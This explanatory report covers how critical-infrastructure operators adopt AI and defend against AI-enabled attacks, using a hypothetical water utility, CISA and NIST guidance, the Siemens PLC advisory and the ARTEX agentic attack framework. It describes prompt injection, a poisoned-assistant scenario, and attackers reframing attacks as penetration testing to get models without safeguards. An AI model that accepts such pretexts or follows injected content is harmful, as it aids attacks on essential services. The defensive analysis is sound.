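# Integrating AI into high-stakes systems while defending them against AI-enabled attacks

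## Why do operators of critical systems face two AI problems at once?

A high-stakes system is one whose failure can cause death, injury, large financial loss or the loss of an essential service. Examples include power grids, water plants, hospitals, banks and large communications networks. Their operators are adding artificial intelligence (AI) for jobs such as balancing load on a grid, predicting which machine will break next and sorting security alerts. Attackers use the same kind of AI to break in. Operators therefore have to keep their own AI from becoming a weak point while also defending against attackers who can use AI to work faster than they used to.

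The maintenance team at a hypothetical water utility serving a mid-sized town has bought an AI assistant. When a technician asks about a noisy pump, the assistant searches the manuals, old work orders, the manufacturer's bulletins and several years of vibration readings, then suggests a diagnosis and drafts a work order. Nobody at the utility thinks of this as a security matter. In the same month, a stranger runs a script that they could not have written without an AI model. The script searches the open internet for industrial controllers and finds one of the utility's, because the contractor who installed the pump had left a modem on the controller for remote support and told no one.

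The outside threat in that story is realistic. In August 2026, the US intelligence agency NSA and four other federal agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to target Siemens controllers in the United States. An industry specialist interviewed about the warning in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) said that most users of such controllers do not know theirs are exposed, because an outside vendor introduced the exposure.

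### The machines and the models

Like other industrial operators, the utility runs two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) handles business data such as bills, email and work orders. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls a physical process. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of the work in OT. They are small industrial computers that read sensors and drive equipment such as pumps and valves. For example, a PLC might read the water level in a storage tank and start a pump whenever the level drops below two metres.

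Engineers map these machines with the Purdue model, which sorts industrial networks into levels, from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. The levels below follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies. The right-hand column applies these levels to the invented utility.

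| Purdue level | What sits there | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine analyser, pump motor, valve |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | The PLC that starts the pump |
| 2: local supervisory | Control systems and operator screens for one process | The screen for one treatment line |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Systems that oversee the site, and historians (databases of past readings) | Years of vibration and flow data |
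| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Business IT | Email, billing, work orders, the AI assistant |

According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data that the operator has exported from the lower levels. The assistant fits this pattern because it runs on the business network and reads copies of level 3 records. In theory, several layers separate it from the pumps. The contractor's modem bypasses those layers because it connects a level 1 device directly to the internet.

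CISA also distinguishes safety, which is freedom from the physical harm a process can cause, from security, which is the protection of information and systems against attackers. Too much chlorine in the water mains is a safety failure, and a stolen password is a security failure. Someone using the stolen password could cause the excess chlorine, but so could a faulty sensor. Measures that improve one can weaken the other. For example, a login screen that keeps strangers out will also keep out an operator who forgets the password during a flood.

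The definition of AI in CISA's guidance comes from US law and is broad enough to include rule-based automation that plants have run for many years, so CISA concentrates on newer techniques. Machine-learning models learn patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. An AI component is any part of a larger system whose output comes from such a model. A large language model is a machine-learning model that takes a request in ordinary language and generates a reply. Its engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same request can produce different replies, which is awkward near equipment that people expect to behave the same way every time.

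An AI agent is software in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with limited human direction. The utility's assistant becomes an agent once it can file the work order and order the part by itself. Agents and assistants are both vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that a language model reads and the model follows that text as an instruction.

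### Three roles for AI in security

For the utility, AI is something to protect, a possible tool of defence and a tool of attack. "AI security" can refer to any of the three, and each calls for different work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has organised draft guidance around these three roles. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025; NIST IR 8596) gives each role a one-word name.

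- **Secure** is the protection of AI systems and of everything they rely on, including their data and suppliers. Weaknesses in AI tend to be harder to predict, find and diagnose than those in other software, and some are inherent in the model or its training data. An operator may find such a flaw and have no patch to install.
- **Defend** is the use of AI in security work. Models can sift large volumes of alerts, pick out the serious ones and suggest what to do during an attack. Some security teams are experimenting with groups of agents that check one another.
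- **Thwart** is resilience against AI-enabled attacks, meaning attacks in which AI does or speeds up some of the attacker's work, whether or not the target uses AI. They range from convincing fake emails to agentic offensive frameworks, software that uses AI agents to automate stages of a cyberattack. Megas and colleagues single out the speed and scale of such attacks, how easily people can launch them, and AI's capacity to adapt. They expect many to go undetected until defenders understand them better, so any count of recorded cases is probably too low.

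Most of the draft is tables. NIST's existing voluntary Cybersecurity Framework divides security into six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and then into 106 outcomes that an organisation should reach. Megas and colleagues propose a priority for each outcome under Secure, Defend and Thwart. A 1 means high priority, a 2 means moderate and a 3 means "foundational", which they distinguish from low.

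The same outcome can rank differently by role. Knowing which services the organisation depends on ranks 1 under Secure, 2 under Defend and 3 under Thwart. For the utility, this outcome means finding out which repairs would stall if the assistant went down. Setting the organisation's tolerance for risk ranks 2 under Secure and Defend but 1 under Thwart, on the reasoning that new kinds of attack may call for new limits.

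Megas and colleagues describe these numbers as a subjective ranking. They based it on field observation and expert judgement, and did not measure which outcomes prevent the most harm. For many entries in the governance tables, they note only that standard cybersecurity practices apply, so a fair part of protecting AI is ordinary security that the operator should be doing anyway.

The draft is also some way from final. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* records more than 1,400 comments in 144 submissions from the comment period that closed on 30 January 2026. Commenters asked for clearer relationships between the three areas, changes to the priorities, more on agents and an explanation of "standard cybersecurity practices apply". NIST (2026) reopened the three-level priority scheme itself for discussion at a working session in April. In December 2025, NIST planned to release a fuller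 public draft during 2026, but in mid-November the project page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". Operators can safely use the draft's vocabulary, though its priorities may change.

NIST's project page is now headed *Cyber SI Profile* because President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which CISA also uses, and some agency pages still mix the two terms (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). In US government documents published since then, "super intelligence" usually means AI in general, including, for example, a model that predicts when a bearing will wear out. Elsewhere the term still refers to a hypothetical machine that surpasses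 people at nearly everything.

### How the problems feed each other

Megas and colleagues treat the three areas as supporting one another. Well-secured AI is a better defensive tool, and knowing how attackers use AI helps an organisation decide what to protect. The links also help attackers, as the maintenance assistant illustrates.

The assistant needs pump data to answer questions about pumps, so someone has to copy readings from the operational technology (OT) network to wherever the model runs, which may be a vendor's cloud. This creates a new data flow, and CISA warns that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan attacks with more targeted physical effects.

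The assistant also makes the operator dependent on its suppliers. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, defines the AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run the system, including training data, model weights, the document collections a model searches, software libraries, cloud hosts and update channels. Two utilities on opposite sides of a country may have only a vendor in common, but an attacker who compromises that vendor puts both at risk at once.

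The risk also depends on the assistant's privileges. An attacker gains little by steering an assistant that can only read manuals. If it can also file work orders, message staff or change settings, the attacker can do those things too. The standard answer is least privilege, the rule that each person, program or agent gets only the access its task needs. Thapa and colleagues use a broader term, bounded deployment, for using an AI component with deliberate limits on its authority, its connections and the harm it can do.

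They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical electricity operator, whose assistant, much like the water utility's, helps with incidents and maintenance planning:

1. An attacker compromises something upstream that the assistant depends on, such as a document source or a model update.
2. During a stressful period on the grid, the assistant recommends a switching or diagnostic step that is unsafe but looks plausible.
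3. A tired operator with incomplete information accepts it, because it resembles normal procedure.
4. The step puts stress on neighbouring systems, while other tools reuse the same wrong information and slow down the recovery.

The attacker in this scenario never has to reach a controller, because an authorised employee carries out the harmful step. Purdue-style network layers do little to prevent this, since the employee is allowed to act on the bad advice. The scenario is a thought experiment, though, and doesn't show how often all four steps would succeed in a row. For example, a sceptical operator at step 3 would stop the attack.

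AI makes such routes easier for attackers to find and use. Forging a service bulletin that would fool a pump engineer used to require someone who knew pumps. Meanwhile, defenders may not have settled who is responsible. Participants in NIST's working sessions described a tension between accelerating AI adoption and unclear ownership of the risk. At the hypothetical utility, the maintenance team bought the assistant and probably assumes that IT is monitoring it.

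The utility could avoid the new data flow, suppliers and privileges by refusing AI, and for some uses that will be the right decision. But refusing it would also leave the utility's defenders slower. The agencies behind the August warning described AI-generated scripts as "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build working attack tools. Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security-testing firm Frenos, told Greig that attackers once needed expertise and now need only time, and less of it as AI improves. A security team that reads every alert by hand then has less time to act before attackers use a newly published flaw.

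US policy assumes that defenders need AI too. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs federal agencies to expand access to AI-enabled security tools, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. It also encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain critical infrastructure operators access to new models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order is evidence of what the government believes, but it doesn't show that a small water utility fares worse without AI tools.

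The utility could also use AI in some parts of its system and not others. It could give its security staff an AI tool for sorting alerts on the business network and keep AI out of levels 0 to 2. That would recover some of the speed without putting a model between a sensor and a pump, though the alert tool would still need securing.

### What remains for an operator with no AI

Even if the utility turns down the assistant and every other AI product, attackers can still try to reach its PLC through the modem. In July 2026 attackers targeted internet-connected PLCs at more than 100 US water systems, and the consequences included boil-water notices and a switch to manual operation, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*.

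The most useful response also requires no AI. In Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT*, CISA advises the water sector to take publicly exposed PLCs and other OT off the internet as soon as possible. If an old controller has a flaw that nobody can fix soon, isolating it is a compensating control, meaning a protection used in place of a fix. This limits the argument for using AI because of its speed. Unplugging the modem protects a utility from a script that scans the internet for open controllers better than reading alerts faster does.

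Staff also remain a target. Megas and colleagues describe attacks on personnel as a leading means of entry for AI-enabled attackers, who can now produce personalised emails and fake audio or video with little effort. A utility that has never bought an AI product is just as vulnerable to a call that imitates the plant manager's voice and asks for a password.

Operators also can't easily be sure that they have no AI. Participants in NIST's sessions said it was difficult to tell when a product has AI embedded in it, and a routine update to a monitoring package could add a model without anyone at the utility choosing one. Employees bring in their own AI too, such as a public chatbot they use for troubleshooting or code. Thapa and colleagues call this shadow AI when the use is unapproved or undocumented. A technician who pastes an alarm log into a public chatbot sends data out of the plant, and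 the utility has no record of it.

An operator can also be affected by other organisations' AI. If a bad recommendation from a grid operator's AI assistant contributes to an outage, a water plant's pumps stop, whatever the plant's own AI policy. Barbara Cuthill, who co-wrote the draft profile, said in NIST's announcement of its three focus areas, Secure, Defend and Thwart, that "ultimately every organization will have to deal with all three". For an operator that believes it has no AI, Thwart is the most urgent, and Secure begins with checking whether that belief is correct.

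## Where is AI used in high-stakes systems, and when is it worth adding?

New York's utility regulator opened an inquiry on 17 September 2026 into how much AI the state's gas, water and electric companies already use, according to Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. Each company must file a complete inventory of its AI uses and disclose its policies for them. The regulator already knew of some uses, such as predicting outages and analysing drone images of vegetation, but told utilities that the full extent "remains unclear", Utility Dive reported.

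### Uses from the field device to the office

At level 0 of the Purdue model, sensors mostly supply data to AI models that run elsewhere. T&D World (2025) describes one such AI model, Southern California Edison's AWARE, which detects small distortions in the electrical waveform. These distortions may mean that equipment is under stress but hasn't failed yet.

Some models are small enough to run at level 1, inside a modern PLC or similar controller. CISA lists their uses as detecting anomalies locally, balancing load and keeping equipment in a known safe state.

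Level 2 includes the screens that operators watch, where a single fault can set off many alarms at once. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electricity industry, has built aLLarMa, a language-model tool that ranks alarms by urgency and answers plain-English questions about them. EPRI has made it freely available to test. Using it would bring a language model closer to the equipment than usual.

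At level 3, predictive maintenance models search years of stored readings for signs that a machine needs work. Con Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to find equipment problems before they affect customers or public safety.

On the business networks at levels 4 and 5, Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, is rolling out several hundred licences for Google's Gemini Enterprise. It is also adopting Google's AI tools to forecast weather, electricity demand and its finances.

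### How much authority the AI has

The Purdue level shows where an AI component sits, but not how much it can do. An alarm tool in a control room may be unable to change anything, while an agent on the business network may be able to spend money. It helps to also sort uses by authority, from least to most: analysis, recommendation, action after approval, and direct control.

Suppose a model at the hypothetical water utility wrongly concludes that a healthy pump is about to fail.

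| Authority | What the AI does | What the error leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Shows a high failure score on a screen | A technician spends ten minutes checking the pump |
| Recommendation | Advises stopping the pump and replacing a bearing | If the technician agrees, the utility replaces a good bearing |
| Action after approval | Prepares the shutdown and carries it out once an operator clicks "approve" | One hurried click stops a healthy pump |
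| Direct control | Stops the pump | Water pressure falls before anyone has looked at the reading |

The model makes the same mistake in every row, but people have fewer chances and less time to catch it. The expected cost of wrong shutdowns is the number of errors, times the share nobody catches, times the cost of each wrong shutdown. Say the model makes 10 errors a year and a wrong shutdown costs $20,000. If technicians catch nine out of ten bad recommendations, the expected cost is $20,000 a year. If operators approving shutdowns in a hurry catch only half, it is $100,000. If the model controls shutdowns directly, with no other safeguard, it is $200,000.

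These numbers are invented, and in practice the share that people catch can change. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose manual skills and overlook safety information that the AI has missed. Someone who has approved 500 good recommendations may barely read the next one. AI that only analyzes data can also be dangerous. An alarm tool with no authority over any equipment can still effectively hide a real emergency by ranking it fortieth on the list.

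The California Independent System Operator, which coordinates grid reliability across much of the western United States, uses AI mainly for analysis and recommendation. Every day it receives more than 500 new requests to take generators out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. Reviewing a day's outages takes about 40 hours of analyst time. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that a group of language-model agents now analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. The agents flag anomalies and cite the operating procedures they use, and human reviewers make the final decision.

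Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, which built the agents, and gives no figure for analyst hours saved or problems missed, so the eight minutes can't be compared directly with the 40 hours. Latitude Media reported that staff tested each agent separately during the pilot, rather than waiting to check one large system for hallucinations (plausible but false output).

People can also approve a kind of action in advance. Emerald AI's software lets a utility ask a data centre to use less electricity when the grid is under strain, then coordinates changes to computing, cooling and batteries. The utility and the data centre agree beforehand on limits such as the size of the cut and the minimum notice, Emerald's head of product told Utility Dive. The utility still decides when to make a request, but nobody has to approve each adjustment.

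At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, AI agents directly control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. The unit absorbs the gases in a liquid called amine, then uses steam to clean the amine for reuse. Yokogawa (2025) built the agents and trained them on a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives a score for the results. It introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that they could use its safety functions.

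At Fadhili, Yokogawa reports 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less power use and far less manual intervention. These are the vendor's initial results from a system still under evaluation, and they measure efficiency, not safety. CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Fadhili is therefore better seen as a demonstration of what is possible than as a model for the average plant.

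### Measured benefits in health care and finance

Some of the best evidence for AI in a high-stakes setting comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A randomised trial there assigned about 106,000 women to either that standard process or one supported by AI. According to Lund University, the software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. A scan with a low score had one reader instead of two, so the software had some real authority, but a radiologist still looked at every scan.

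In a trial of breast cancer screening, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, versus 73.8% without it (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (the specificity). Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut radiologists' screen-reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

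The researchers mainly wanted to know whether using AI would lead to more cancers being missed at screening and found before the next one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% lower with AI. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. AI narrowly passed the test the researchers had set in advance, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%.

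The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found that clinical AI has the best evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. In both, the software flags possible abnormalities in images, which is a narrower task than diagnosing a patient.

In finance, adoption is easier to document than benefit. In a Deloitte survey, 24% of financial services organisations had moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into production, compared with 28% in life sciences and health care. These figures don't show whether a bank's model catches more fraud, or how many legitimate payments it blocks. A bank could find out much as the Swedish researchers did, by randomly sending some payments through its old checks and others through the new model, then counting missed fraud and wrongly blocked customers over the following months.

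### When is AI worth adding to operational technology?

The most detailed official advice on this question is CISA's joint guidance on AI in operational technology, published on 3 December 2025. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre led the work, with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary, and its contributors included companies that sell security products, such as Darktrace, Fortinet and Nozomi Networks.

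The guidance has four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Learn how it fails, train staff to check it and agree with suppliers on who is responsible for what.
2. **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** Decide whether there is a business case, and look at the data, vendors and integration problems involved.
3. **Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks.** Assign responsibilities, and test the system before and after it goes live.
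4. **Embed oversight and failsafe practices.** Monitor the AI and plan for its failure, with people remaining responsible for safety.

The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can make things up. This rules out using a model to decide whether a boiler is safe to restart, but not to search pump manuals. It arguably also rules out a model whose answer a tired operator will treat as the decision.

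NSA (2025), one of the nine agencies, summarises the test for any AI in OT as whether clear benefits outweigh the risks. The guidance illustrates this with a fictional company that wants AI to predict failures in an industrial generator. Its targets are 30 days' warning of a failure, 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness, none of which have been achieved in the example. The company also requires data protection, a cap on the system's network bandwidth use, and few false alarms.

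The last requirement can be hard to meet when failures are rare. A company might have 100 generators, two of which will fail in the next 30 days. If its model catches 90% of coming failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy machines, it will raise an average of 1.8 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones. Nearly three in four alarms would be false and could send technicians to healthy machines. For this reason, CISA tells operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real problems.

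The example mentions only the risk of replacing equipment too early. Missing a failure could be worse if the company had cut its routine inspections because it trusted the model. If it had kept the inspections, a missed failure would leave it roughly as well off as it was before using the model.

#### Would a simpler tool do?

CISA tells operators to check whether an established tool already meets the need, but the generator example doesn't include that comparison. The obvious alternatives are an alarm that sounds when vibration passes a fixed limit, a trend line through past readings, and maintenance after a set number of running hours. These are cheaper to run, and their failures are easier to explain.

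Suppose the generator is down for 200 hours a year, so meeting the 25% target would save 50 hours. If a vibration alarm alone would save 40, AI adds only 10. The savings from those 10 hours have to cover the cost of the model, the data connection and securing both. The 30-day warning is valuable if a replacement part takes three weeks to arrive and the alarm gives only one week's notice, but a week is enough if the part is already in stock.

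The case for Santee Cooper's forecasting project is clearer, because the existing method has a known weakness. Conventional weather forecasts do well for 24 to 48 hours and then become much less accurate, according to Raiford Smith of Google Cloud, which sells the alternative. Tami Wilson, the utility's chief financial officer, said a one-degree error can shift demand by about 100 megawatts. Buying emergency power to cover a shortfall can cost up to $100,000 an hour. Wilson hopes to save millions of dollars a year. Those savings are still a projection, but the utility can check the model against the weather every day and go back to the old method if the model does worse.

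### AI that operators didn't choose

Vendors, rather than operators, often decide whether to add AI. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. It advises operators to require vendors by contract to say what the AI features do and where the models run. Operators should also control whether vendors may train on their data, and be able to switch the AI features off.

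*Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory (INL), sorts grid-control products into four groups. "Traditional" products show no evidence of AI, "emerging" ones have it planned or in development, "hybrid" ones connect to outside AI, and "native" ones have it in their core functions. INL relied on vendors' public claims, which it hasn't tested, and warns that marketing may overstate what products can do. Operators would want to know where a hybrid product sends their data and whether a native product's AI can be turned off.

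Shadow AI, the unapproved use by staff described earlier, is even harder to count. New York's utilities can list only the AI they know about, and employees have little reason to report their own chatbot accounts. Banning chatbots may just make staff less open about using them. Santee Cooper is giving staff an approved AI tool as an alternative and training them to handle confidential data.

### How common is AI in critical sectors?

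Estimates of AI use depend heavily on who is surveyed and what counts as use. The *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026) from Cisco, which sells the network equipment that industrial AI needs, surveyed companies with revenue above $100 million. It found that 61% of industrial organisations were running AI in live operations. RCR Wireless (2026) reported that only 20% called their deployments mature and fully scaled.

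Official European figures are lower. In 2025, 34% of electricity and utilities companies in the EU used at least one AI technology, compared with 20% of all companies, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*.

Much of this use is probably in offices and planning departments. In an S&P Global survey of energy and utilities companies, 35% called generative AI "fully integrated" across the organisation, but only 23% said the same of pattern recognition, which is older and better suited to machinery. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* found that 62% of utilities use AI to forecast demand and 53% use it for predictive maintenance and equipment monitoring. Verdantix's *Market Insight* reports that real-time autonomous control of the grid remains limited. AI for OT security is also at an early stage. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI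 Deployment* (2026) found that 7.9% of respondents use it for several functions.

### Should operators adopt quickly or wait?

The case for adding AI quickly is that the work is already becoming more than staff can handle. At the panel Khuhro describes, EPRI's Vikas Singhvi said that grid operators have more data to interpret and more scenarios to weigh, often with less experience than their predecessors. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, argues that machine-learning recommendations can help staff decide faster at critical moments. Delay can also harm patients, because if the Swedish results hold elsewhere, screening programmes that wait will miss cancers that AI-supported screening would have found.

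Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, thinks operators are adopting AI too fast. In the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), he argues that they must first be able to see what is happening on their own operational technology (OT) networks. Many already can't establish why something went wrong, because they monitor only their IT systems or hardly monitor anything. Adding software that makes its own decisions gives them another possible cause to investigate, and they still lack the records to do it. Lee also says that pressure from boards and investors is leading operators to shorten tests and scrutinize new vendors less, though some of those vendors may not survive a fall in the AI market.

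Dragos sells this kind of monitoring, so Lee has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Lee's main statistic is that organisations with comprehensive OT visibility detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring, since companies that can afford it probably also have larger security teams and better backups.

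The argument about missing records still holds without the statistic, and it matters most when AI controls equipment directly. If an AI controller opens the wrong valve and nobody has logged the readings it received, engineers may be unable to tell whether the cause was a bad model, a broken sensor or an intruder. A tool that forecasts demand from exported data is much easier to check and to stop using, so an operator with patchy monitoring could reasonably start with one.

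The water utility's first step would be to list every device on its OT network and every connection to the outside, which should reveal the contractor's modem.

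## How do attackers use AI against critical systems?

The contractor's modem at the hypothetical water utility would have been a weak point even without AI. An attacker still has to find it, work out what is behind it, get past the login and learn enough about the controller to misuse it. AI can do part of the work at each stage. The two best-documented cases, both from 2026, involve reconnaissance and data theft, with no reported physical damage.

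### Finding exposed devices

Attackers rarely need to scan the internet themselves, because scanning services keep catalogues of devices that anyone can reach online. Defenders use the same catalogues to find their own mistakes. In August 2026, attackers were using these catalogues to look for Siemens controllers with outdated software or weak protection, according to NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A, 2026).

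A catalogue entry may give little more than a model number and a software version. Someone then has to find the manual, look up published flaws and decide whether the device is worth attacking. Doc McConnell, a former CISA branch chief, told Alspach (2026) in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* that AI can gather the documentation and identify existing attack tools. That matters most for unusual equipment, which used to have some protection because it was too much trouble to study. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that an attacker can now do throwaway work on a single target because it costs "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". His figures aren't measurements, but the cost has dropped enough to change who gets attacked.

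On the business side, AI agents are good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services, staff apps and the back ends of mobile apps. A water utility might protect its billing website carefully but forget the portal where a pump supplier uploaded invoices in 2019.

### Deceiving staff

Attackers can also trick employees into giving them access. Fraudsters used to choose between sending one generic message to thousands of people and researching a careful message to one person. With a language model, they can tailor messages to many people with little effort. The model can read a hospital's staff pages, job adverts and supplier announcements, then write a different email to each person in the finance department, in good English and about a delivery they are expecting.

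Voice cloning does the same for phone calls. The software imitates a person's voice from a recording, and senior staff at banks and hospitals often have recordings online. A bank's payments clerk might get a call in the finance director's voice asking for an urgent transfer. A hospital help desk might get a call in a surgeon's voice saying that he is locked out of the records system ten minutes before an operation. The second call is harder to refuse, since delaying a real surgeon could harm a patient.

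Video calls no longer prove a person's identity either. In early 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering company, paid about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. The worker had been suspicious of the first email, but the call was convincing. The people who sent the email had also arranged the call, so it wasn't an independent check.

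The remedy is to confirm the request through a channel the requester didn't choose. The clerk hangs up, finds the finance director's number in the bank's directory and calls back. Replying to the email or calling a number in it doesn't count. Calling back through the directory works even against a perfect imitation, because the clerk doesn't have to judge whether the voice is real.

Staff will skip the step if they have to do it for everything, so it makes sense to reserve it for a short list of requests, such as payments to new accounts, password resets, new remote access and changes to equipment settings. A hospital also needs a version that takes seconds, such as a ward manager confirming in person that the surgeon is there. The second channel should use a separate login, because an intruder who controls the finance director's email account may also control their chat account.

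The check is also needed when software receives the request. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) advises against letting any internal tool that reads outside material, such as invoices, start a payment without human validation. The person validating the payment needs evidence besides the invoice.

### Getting in and moving around

To enter a system without help from staff, an attacker needs a working login or a flaw in the software. Many logins are easy to guess because the installer never changed the factory settings. Exploiting a flaw requires code that works on that particular version of the software, and the first attempt usually fails. AI shortens the cycle of trying, reading the error and trying again. According to the FBI, signs that an AI agent is at work include rapid changes to failed requests, faster decisions and the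 use of newly discovered passwords.

A vendor's security update can also help attackers. It changes the faulty part of a program, so comparing the old and new versions gives clues about the flaw. Experts told Alspach that attackers can use AI for this comparison, which leaves operators less time to install the update.

Once inside a network, an intruder has to learn which accounts can reach which machines, which is slow, dull work for a person. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) records AI agents listing more than 110,000 entries in a directory of users and computers and checking which Windows machines lacked a particular security product. The agents also tried several ways of reaching the servers that manage logins for a whole network, but endpoint protection (security software on individual machines) blocked them. The methods were well known,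 so existing software could recognise them even though an AI agent was choosing the steps.

Agents also combine small security weaknesses. For example, the water utility might have a test account with a weak password and access to a shared folder, where an old script contains an administrator's password. An auditor might rate each problem as minor, but together they give an intruder control of the business network. The FBI therefore recommends fixing the exposures that lie on a path to critical systems, rather than simply working down a list sorted by severity.

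### The Siemens controllers: what the agencies observed

AA26-231A is the clearest official account of AI-generated tools aimed at OT. It covers five families of Siemens S7 controllers, including F-series models that perform safety functions. Attackers most often targeted critical manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

The agencies describe an attack in which the attackers find a controller on the internet, get in through known flaws or through missing or default passwords, and use AI to write scripts around a free, publicly available library for communicating with Siemens equipment. They disguise these scripts as ordinary monitoring software, so a security team that notices one may mistake it for a legitimate tool.

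An attacker can use the scripts to read a controller's memory and learn how the process works, or to write to the memory and change the process. At the water utility, a changed value might keep the pump running after the tank is full.

| Status in AA26-231A | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Observed | Searching for exposed controllers, refining scripts with AI, using weak logins, reading and writing data on controllers |
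| Assessed as likely | Long-term reconnaissance to develop capabilities and prepare for disruption |
| Listed as possible | Stopped processes, injuries, damaged equipment, stolen data and knock-on effects at connected sites |
| Reported physical damage | None |

Writing values is the most worrying activity in the "observed" row. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA say it was "potentially" for reconnaissance, testing or preparing a later attack. An attacker who has written one harmless value has tested most of what is needed to write a harmful one. In line with the agencies' assessment, Brian Proctor of Frenos told Greig that the activity was "the first half of an effects operation" and that the second half would take little more effort.

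*U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, rather than confirmed destructive attacks. The advisory doesn't name the attackers, count the controllers they reached or explain how the agencies knew that AI had written the scripts. It also doesn't link the scripts to the July attacks that disrupted US water systems. Greig reported that those attacks allegedly involved Iranian hackers.

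The disguise makes a program's name poor evidence of what it is. The agencies suggest that defenders look at behaviour instead, such as a connection from a computer that engineers don't use, a change outside the maintenance window, or a new setting with no matching work order. The water utility could check for the last of these with a spreadsheet, if somebody records its work orders and the controller's changes.

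### ARTEX and the autumn of 2026

Companies pay specialists to break into their systems with permission, a service called penetration testing. ARTEX, free software that automates this work, has become the best-known framework for carrying out attacks with AI agents. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents turns it into commands and runs them. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

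ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. On the attacker-controlled copies that investigators examined, Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI attributes this to their capability, their low cost and a lack of observable safeguards when the user describes the job as penetration testing. If one AI company refuses such requests, the attacker can connect a different model.

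A developer called "Autumn-27" released ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, and criminals were using it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but denied responsibility for crimes committed with it (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). By then other people had copies, and a commercial version also exists.

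Researchers have tried to measure the spread of ARTEX by counting its control panels that are visible from the internet. They had found more than 1,600 by early November. ThreatRoundup reported that a later count, covering 1 June to 24 November, found 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the software. Withdrawing the original clearly didn't stop people from installing it. The later count covers almost six months, so the two figures don't show a fivefold rise in a few weeks. Some of the panels also belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

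#### Victims

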